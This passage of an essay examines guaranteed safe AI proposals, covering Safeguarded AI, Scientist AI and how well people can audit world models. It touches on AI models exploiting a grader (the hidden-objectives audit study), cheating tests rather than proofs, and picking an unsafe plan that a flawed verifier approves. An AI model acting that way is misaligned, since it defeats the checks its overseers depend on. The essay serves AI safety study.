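Engineers and scientists have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues think building models by hand probably gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions. But they concede that hand-built models may not be accurate enough when an AI deals directly with very complex systems, such as human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems.

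For such cases, they suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs, which might reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The reliability of these programs is a separate problem, as the earlier experiments with language models showed. Another option is to train a neural network to sample theories in proportion to how probable the data make them, which would normally reach only Level 2. To make the theories easier to inspect, the designers could favor ones that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss.

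Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that a highly accurate one would be a very general AI. They conclude that designers may sometimes have to give up interpretability for accuracy.

They propose avoiding this trade-off by listing what a person might do without predicting how likely each action is. For example, someone tired of false alarms might take the battery out. A readable model could list two possibilities, "leaves the battery in" and "takes the battery out", and require the AI to meet the specification in both cases. Without a battery the alarm never rings, so the AI never phones, the probability of an unreported fire rises to 0.01, and the system fails the specification. The model is still easy to read, but the verifier now rejects an AI that would be safe in most homes. The designers could add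 a battery sensor or assume that nobody touches the battery, but an auditor would then have to decide whether to believe that assumption.

### A small error repeated many times

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to reflect the possibility that the world model is wrong. In a footnote, they give a simple example in which the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. If the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, then the AI should meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

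(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in ten thousand. After 1,000 steps, the guarantee still holds with a probability of about 0.90. After 10,000 steps, the probability is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An AI that makes one decision a minute would take 10,000 steps in about a week. To keep the probability at 0.99 for that many steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

The 0.37 is a lower limit because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The figure also depends on how the errors are related. The formula is valid if the chance of an error at each step is at most 0.0001 given that the model has been right so far. If a hidden fault is instead certain to show up exactly once, at a random point in the 10,000 steps, the chance of an error at any particular step is still 0.0001, but the model is certain to be wrong at some point. At the other extreme, the model might have a 0.0001 chance of being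 wrong throughout and otherwise always be right, so the guarantee would hold with probability 0.9999.

Also, nobody can determine the value of ε by reading the model. About 30,000 correct predictions in a row would support a value of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, but only if the errors are independent and conditions stay the same.

One way to limit the damage is to approve an AI for a short period and verify it again before extending the approval. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup system if events contradict the world model. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup that can stop it safely.

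### ARIA's original plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI program, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The program's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would use mathematical models of an AI's surroundings to let the AI act only within agreed limits. Because every guarantee would depend on these models, Dalrymple wrote that they "must be audited by teams of humans" and written in a language people can understand.

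He expected AI to help people write the models. The program's machine-learning part would have adapted leading AI models to assist teams of scientists and engineers. The assistants would have extracted equations from scientific papers, used spreadsheet data to fill in probabilistic models, and discussed parts of a model with people, much as programmers review each other's code. The aim was to reach Levels 2 to 4.

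Dalrymple also narrowed the task by choosing suitable applications. A good first application would be reasonably predictable and already understood by scientists in principle, and difficult mainly because it had many parts. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. He warned in a footnote that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes could contain bias in its numbers or structure that would be hard to notice.

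### What happened to the AI assistants

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the process of selecting a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the team would have developed would soon be available anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any team.

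Nora Ammann, another member of the guaranteed safe AI group, later succeeded him as director, and he became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's second thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann confirms that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to software tools. She says the program also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

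ARIA therefore dropped its plan to train special AI assistants for writing world models, but it still wants AI to help people write them. That goal now belongs to the part of the program that designs ways for people and AI to work together, which the software company HASH leads. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes its work as studying how people and AI agents write and audit world models, specifications and proofs together. General-purpose AI models would presumably take the place of the specially trained assistants.

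Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the models and proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The software would help by flagging unusual cases and hidden assumptions and directing people's attention to where it is most needed. If this succeeds, a small team could oversee a much larger group of AI agents, but the team would also depend on the software to flag what matters.

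The program's tools should still be able to represent Bayesian networks, since Ammann lists probabilistic graphical models among the models they should support. She compares the goal to the relational databases that businesses have used since the 1970s, but for an age in which "the heaviest users are AI agents rather than humans". The tools would store models as structured objects that machines can search and edit, and a separate interface would make the models legible to people.

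According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The rules of a computer program are easier to write down than those of a supply chain, so this change may make accurate world models easier to build. But ARIA's program will provide less evidence about whether people can audit models of messier systems.

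Some of that evidence may still come from projects that were already under way. In one, a team led by two HASH executives interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Ammann also hopes to extend the tools to scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. She notes that in such fields it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

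### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, is pursuing a different design at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper also argues that imperfect specifications are a problem for formal certification, because nobody can list every unacceptable behavior in advance.

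Its solution is to consider several interpretations of a specification and to block an action if a violation is too likely under any plausible one. For example, a pan that flares up and goes out again might or might not count as a fire under "no unreported fires". If it does, the probability of a fire is 0.05 per evening, and the probability that the AI that phones only when the alarm rings without steam would fail to report one is about 0.007. If the limit were 0.002, the Scientist AI would block this AI's plan, even though the plan is acceptable under the narrower interpretation.

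*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that one statement is true given others, for example that there is a fire in the kitchen given that the alarm is ringing. Each statement is a yes-or-no variable written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code.

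The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a neighbor says there is a fire, the data record only that the neighbor said so, not whether there is a fire. This is meant to stop the Predictor from simply imitating what people say. It also addresses the earlier problem of the covered camera, where a program might learn to report what a person watching the footage would say. The Predictor can answer both what a person would say and what is true, but Bengio and colleagues assume but have not proved that it will learn to keep the two separate in areas where most of the data are claims.

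### Can people read its theories?

People are mostly not meant to read the Predictor's theories. In the paper's mathematics, a theory is a causal model that determines each variable from its parents and random noise, much like a Bayesian network. Bengio and colleagues say the model has too many variables to be an explicit list of equations, so they suggest thinking of it as a program that can produce the equation for any variable on request.

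In principle, the right answer to a question is the average of every possible theory's answer, weighted by how well each theory explains the data. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so a neural network learns to estimate it. The theories define what the network should output, but the Predictor doesn't store them as programs that people could open and read.

People can read something else, which is the reasoning behind an individual answer. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use an "Explainer", which suggests other statements that may be relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and averages over the possibilities. In a simplified version of the alarm example, the explanation might be:

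| Statement from the Explainer | Probability if the alarm is ringing | Probability of fire in that case |
|---|---|---|
| There is steam in the bathroom | 74.3% | 1.9% |
| There is no steam in the bathroom | 25.7% | 49% |

The average is 0.743 × 0.019 + 0.257 × 0.49, or about 14.0%. This explanation is useful because it includes the steam and shows how much it matters. A reader can also check whether the Predictor gives the same 14.0% when it answers directly, since training is supposed to penalize inconsistent answers.

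However, the 1.9% and the 49% are further outputs of the neural network, so the reader can't look up where they came from. In the alarm network, they follow from six numbers that an alarm engineer could check one at a time. The reader could ask the neural network to explain its numbers too, but would eventually reach numbers that it supplied without explanation.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the suggested statements help determine the answer, so the explanations aren't just rationalizations produced afterward. But they acknowledge that the neural network could encode beliefs it can't express in words, which would never appear in an explanation. Their proposal therefore only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

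### A safety argument without an auditor

Because people can't read the whole world model, the argument for the Predictor's safety relies mainly on how LawZero would train it. The training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it has no direct reason to learn to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues then derive a limit on the risk:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

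R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but it doesn't measure either.

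A guardrail adds a further check by comparing how likely harm is if the system answers and if it does not. If these probabilities were 1% and 0.1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about ten, so a guardrail that allowed only a fivefold increase would withhold the answer.

This guarantee is also relative to a model. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would derive from the training data. They say their theorems don't settle whether those data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. If nothing in the data suggested that the two pumps shared a power supply, even a perfect Predictor could underestimate the risk that both would fail. LawZero (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems built on the Predictor.

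### Modeling the failures of an AI system

Explicit models can also describe how an AI system's own safeguards might fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees among the ways to do this, and their example is several different AI models that each screen for malicious requests. If two of these models each miss 1% of such requests and fail independently, only 0.01% get past both.

As with the two pumps, a shared cause could make the true figure much higher. Two screening models trained on the same examples may both miss a new kind of attack. A Bayesian network could represent this with an arrow from a "new kind of attack" variable to each model's failure.

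### Who would read what?

The proposals divide the work between people and machines in different ways.

| Proposal | What people would read | What they would leave to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI, Level 2 | Their own existing models, as a test of the learned ones | Most of the learned models |
| Guaranteed safe AI, Level 3 | The whole world model | Possibly a first draft of the model |
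| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | The world model and the specification | Much of the drafting and the search for proofs |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 plan | Mainly specifications and assumptions, with software to direct their attention | Most of the drafting and the search for proofs |
| Scientist AI | The criteria for harm and the reasoning behind individual answers | The theories and the probabilities |

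Level 3 and the 2024 plan require people who can find an error anywhere in a model, while the Scientist AI requires people who can follow an argument about a single case. This is a much smaller task, but readers would learn much less about the system, because they would see explanations for only a few of the answers it could give.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof itself. An AI could therefore produce a proof millions of lines long without adding to the auditors' work, but a longer world model would add to it.

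Dalrymple and colleagues also mention an alternative in which researchers would extract a readable version of the AI's own decision rules and prove that those were safe, without a separate world model. They suspect this would often be harder, as in chess, where the rules are much simpler than a description of how to play well. In the household, the AI's policy is simpler than the world model. The policy fits into one sentence, "phone if the alarm is ringing and there is no steam", while the world model needs six probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues say that which of the two is easier to make readable is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between fields.

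## Does the record count against these proposals?

The history of Bayesian networks suggests an argument against Level 3, where experts audit the whole world model:

1. The probabilistic models that people have checked by hand were small.
2. A world model good enough to keep a general-purpose AI safe would be far larger.
3. Human checking can't keep up with a model of that size.
4. So nobody will carry out the full audit, and the safety guarantee will rest on a model that nobody has fully checked.

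### Small models and small budgets

The hand-checked networks were small. MUNIN had about a thousand nodes, and Nathwani needed more than eight hours just to inspect Pathfinder's much smaller graph. But research groups built these networks and nobody required an independent audit, so we can't infer from their size how large a model people could check if they were paid to do it.

At one minute per number, thirty people could read all of Pathfinder's probabilities in a week. The £18 million that Ammann says her program moved into software tools would pay for 180,000 hours at £100 an hour, enough to read 10.8 million numbers. Reading a billion numbers would cost about £1.7 billion, less than the price of a large nuclear power station.

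Money helps less in finding what a model leaves out. Reading a billion numbers in a year would take more than 8,000 people. Each would see a tiny part of the model and could easily miss that it omits something like the sprinkler pumps' shared power supply.

### Billions of unlabeled nodes

In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a reason to expect enormous models. He asks whether programmers would write facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the code of a general AI. If they did, the code would be too long for anyone to understand, because even this fact needs qualifications, since some tires aren't black and black ones look different when muddy. If they didn't, they would have to write a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but the model it learns might still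 be inscrutable, as happened with GPT-3, an early large language model.

In the discussion of his post, one reader described a middle way that people might once have hoped for, in which a learning algorithm would store its knowledge as concepts in a known format. People could then understand how the system used the concepts, even if there were a billion of them. Another reader cited a proof by the AI researcher Shane Legg that only a complex program can predict complex sequences. If that applies here, a better format could make an accurate model of everything easier to search, but it couldn't make the model short.

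A third reader thought most people would accept an unreadable world model if they could read the AI's values. The guaranteed safe AI approach is nearly the opposite, since it allows an unreadable AI but requires a readable world model.

Byrnes had made a similar argument in 2022, in the discussion of Wentworth's post about variable names. He thought a probabilistic model might need fewer nodes than a neural network for the same task, but that a general AI would still need billions or trillions of them, most without labels. He also asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

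The pseudonymous essayist gwern proposed a general rule, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. xuan, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on probabilistic programming, answered with three counterexamples:

- the Unity game engine, which models the physical world
- Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms images
- GLEAMviz, which simulates how diseases spread through populations

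xuan thought these were far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if they were too complex for any one person to understand. People had designed them and could learn to write better ones as their knowledge improved.

Byrnes agreed that gwern had exaggerated. He preferred to say that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for a general AI. He also objected that xuan kept comparing program-like models with neural networks, when he wanted to know whether people could read either kind at the scale a general AI would need.

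The counterexamples show that a team can understand a large model in pieces, but they are weaker evidence that a team could audit one for safety. A game engine only has to look right to players, and an error that no player notices does no harm. An epidemic simulator has to match the world, but it covers one subject, and its variables had names from the start. xuan acknowledged that automatic methods for writing such programs were still at an early stage. Language models have improved those methods since 2022, but people may not be able to check the programs they produce.

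Byrnes is probably right that people couldn't read a model of everything. But he was discussing the model that a general AI would think with, and a verifier may be able to use a much smaller one.

### Modeling only what the specification needs

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in effect, that a world model needs to cover only what matters to the specification. Some valuable guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens, need very little modeling of the world. A system can also combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it. In the household example, a limit on unreported fires requires six probabilities and no facts about tires.

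A broader specification needs a broader model. Suppose the household replaces its limit on unreported fires with the rule "never harm anyone in the home". The model would then have to predict whether a late-night phone call might make someone fall on the stairs, and whether a false alarm might teach the family to ignore real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. They concede that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on so many facts.

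The reply therefore works well for a DNA synthesizer or a fire alarm but badly for a general-purpose assistant, which is what the argument from scale is about.

They also answer the objection that the world is too chaotic to model accurately. They argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true, but an accurate model is not necessarily readable, and the only accurate one might be in the weights of the dangerous AI.

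Another way to keep models small is to write a new one for each question. Some cognitive scientists use language models to choose the relevant considerations and write a short probabilistic program about them. A person could check any one of these programs, but an AI that needed a new one every minute would produce 1,440 a day.

### Bounds instead of predictions

The proposers' next reply is that a model doesn't have to predict behavior it can bound, as with the alarm's battery. Bounds can also protect against a missing arrow. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the engineers assume nothing about how the failures are related, the probability that both fail must lie between 0 and 0.01. The engineers can find this range without thinking of the power supply, and it contains the true figure of 0.0011.

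This addresses part of the historical record, since explicit models repeatedly assumed independence where it didn't hold. But the second pump does not lower the upper bound, and neither would a third. If the limit were 0.002, the verifier would reject sprinklers that meet it. To justify a tighter bound, the engineers would need information about shared causes, and that information could be wrong.

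A bound also covers only the possibilities that the model can express. If the model leaves out the water tank, a verifier can't check the case where the tank is empty and the building burns even though both pumps work. Likewise, the household's list of "leaves the battery in" and "takes the battery out" would miss the person who tapes a plastic bag over the alarm.

### How much checking grows with size

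Checking the numbers in a model is very different from checking for missing connections. The time needed to read the numbers grows in proportion to how many there are. The number of pairs of variables that might lack an arrow or share a hidden cause grows roughly with the square of the number of variables:

| Size of the model | Pairs of variables | Time at one minute per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 37 variables (ALARM) | 666 | 11 hours |
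| 1,041 variables (MUNIN) | 541,320 | 4.5 years of full-time work |
| One million variables | About 500 billion | About 4 million years of full-time work |

Nobody would check every pair of variables in a large model, because most pairs are obviously unrelated. Engineers instead divide large systems into modules. If they split a million variables into 1,000 equal modules, and each module affected the others only through a few declared links, about 500 million pairs would remain within the modules, a thousandth of the original number. This reduction helps explain how teams manage a game engine.

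An auditor can save work by checking components separately only if there are no undeclared links between them, which is hard to guarantee in a physical system. An auditor who checked the safety systems at Browns Ferry one at a time could have missed their shared cable tray.

Proofs are a more promising place to save labor. Ammann acknowledges that proving software correct has scaled poorly to large systems, but expects AI to change this. She cites HACMS, a US military research program in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple adds that it is harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

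The world model has no equivalent checker, because nothing in the alarm network's tables can confirm that the alarm detects 95% of fires when there is no steam. Making proofs easier to produce would give people more time to investigate such questions, but it would not resolve them.

### Can machines do most of the checking?

The proposers also expect AI to help with the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticize a proposed specification or find cases where two candidates give different results. This would help even people who can't read formal logic. People in a household may not understand two formal definitions of "fire", but they can say whether a pan that flares up and goes out should count.

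A machine could also select what people read first. Suppose 1% of MUNIN's 80,592 probabilities are wrong, and a screening program flags 95% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would flag about 4,755 entries. At one minute each, a person could read those in 79 hours, compared with 1,343 hours for the whole network. About 40 of the wrong entries would go unread.

The screening program may have the same blind spots as the program that wrote the model, for instance if both learned from textbooks that omit the same cause. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can help substantially without anyone having to trust it blindly, but she lists how much it can help as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

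*AuXSpec* (2026) reports how often errors remain in formal specifications that are supposed to be correct. Human reviewers found errors in 21 of 300 reference problems, each of which included a program and a formal statement of what it should do. An attempt to prove a program correct exposed an error in one more problem, bringing the confirmed total to 22, or 7.3%.

Human review and proof attempts found mostly different errors, which is a good reason to use both. Among 14 problems with specification errors, the two methods overlapped on only three. The confirmed error rate was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones, which might mean that the hard problems were better written or that reviewers missed more of their errors.

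Language models seem better at flagging possible errors than at confirming them. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested whether they could detect faulty specifications for tools that let users change an assumption and see what follows. The models could flag most of the faulty specifications, but they weren't reliable enough to make the final decision. The paper recommends that people identify the errors and the language model repair them. This supports the proposers' case for explicit models, because a person can point to the faulty part, but it leaves people with the harder job of finding it.

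Writing specifications with AI help looks easier. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks' experience of a verification language each did three tasks with an AI tool and three without. They succeeded in 18 of the 21 tasks they did with the tool. The tasks involved short programs, such as one that sorts a list, and came with tests that only a correct specification would pass. Someone writing a world model of a supply chain has no such tests.

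The clearest figures on people finding errors with AI help come from a different field. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether a court could rule against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by over 25%. The relative gain in accuracy was 6.0%, which implies that accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% and errors fell by almost half. For one requirement, the balance of the debt, errors fell by 62%.

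These gains are impressive, and the assistant doesn't seem to have made people careless, since their confidence rose only modestly. But the reviewers had a list of requirements to check the documents against, while an auditor of a world model also has to ask what should be on the list. None of these four studies measured whether AI assistance helps people find more errors in a formal model of the physical world.

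### Stated assumptions

The proposers' most general reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model makes these assumptions explicit, and that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a specification, probably nobody can guarantee it by any method. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but that a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

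The reply is correct but incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study and the AI 2027 forecast could attack particular numbers because the builders had written them down. However, a model contains only the assumptions that its builders recognized and wrote down. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about software, and the model did not include the physical weakness.

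Testing has an advantage here because it includes causes that nobody has named. Someone who runs both pumps many times in the real building may see them fail together without knowing that they share a power supply. But testing assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, which is hard to defend for an AI that changes its surroundings or can tell when people are testing it. The two methods miss different things, much as review and proof did in *AuXSpec*. Bridge builders had both, with better theory and many collapsed bridges to learn from.

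### How readable are neural networks?

The argument from scale would count against explicit world models in particular only if the alternatives were easier to audit. Researchers have made progress on neural networks with sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into "features" that often respond to something a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) searched one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for up to 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model produced answers in which it claimed to be the bridge.

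That experiment tests whether a name fits, the kind of test Wentworth wanted. But the catalog of features was incomplete. The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the steps by which a later model reached its answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

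People have nevertheless audited a neural network under controlled conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches through the training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model questions and read its replies. Outside doctors faced a similar restriction with Babylon's network.

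This was one planted fault, and the teams knew there was something to find. Even so, none of the experiments on Bayesian networks described earlier gave auditors a comparable task. The numbers in an explicit model are still easier to dispute, at least if people chose its variables. All three neural-network studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their figures may not hold for today's models.

### Rudin's case for readable models

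Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should avoid this problem where they can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation of an unreadable model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. She also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of well-organized, meaningful features.

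Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can read those rules and object that they take sex into account. This shows that a readable model may be available where people assume they need an unreadable one, though it doesn't establish that either model is fair or accurate enough to use in court.

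Rudin's argument supports Bayesian networks for jobs such as diagnosing a disease from named test results. It applies less well to a general AI, whose data include images and ordinary language, and no readable model comes close to matching large language models at their work. The world model in guaranteed safe AI also differs from the explanations she criticizes. It describes the AI's surroundings, not the AI's reasoning, so it can be useful without imitating the AI. But it can still misrepresent the world. Rudin thinks the tradeoff between readability and accuracy is often a myth, while Dalrymple and colleagues expect to face it when they model people.

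### Are 1990s medical networks a fair sample?

Networks are now much faster to build. A language model can draft in minutes what took Nathwani 82 hours, though its expertise is less reliable. Builders can also test many more cases. Pathfinder's builders tried about 70 imagined patients, but a program that takes a millisecond per case could run a million in 17 minutes. Someone would still have to decide which of the million results were wrong, and people don't read or judge probabilities any faster than they did in 1990.

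Missing variables are now easier to find if somebody has written about them. The two oncologists left several standard tests out of their cancer network, and a language model asked to list the tests for that cancer might well have included them. It would be less likely to describe correctly how an electrician wired the pumps in a particular building.

Judging these proposals by the old networks is in some respects too harsh. Their builders had small budgets, and no regulator required anyone else to review the work. The US nuclear industry, where outside peer review of risk models is now routine, may be a better guide to what a well-funded audit can achieve.

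In other respects the medical networks are too easy a test of these proposals, because doctors could check a network against real patients and often needed only a ranking of diseases, not accurate small probabilities.

The patients also weren't searching for mistakes in the network. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that works in normal situations can fail once an AI optimizes for it, so specifications may have to be highly accurate. The same applies to world models. Suppose an AI can choose among 10,000 plans, and the world model is badly wrong about only one, making it look both safe and cheap. A random choice would almost certainly avoid that plan, but an AI that picks the cheapest plan the verifier approves could choose it every time.
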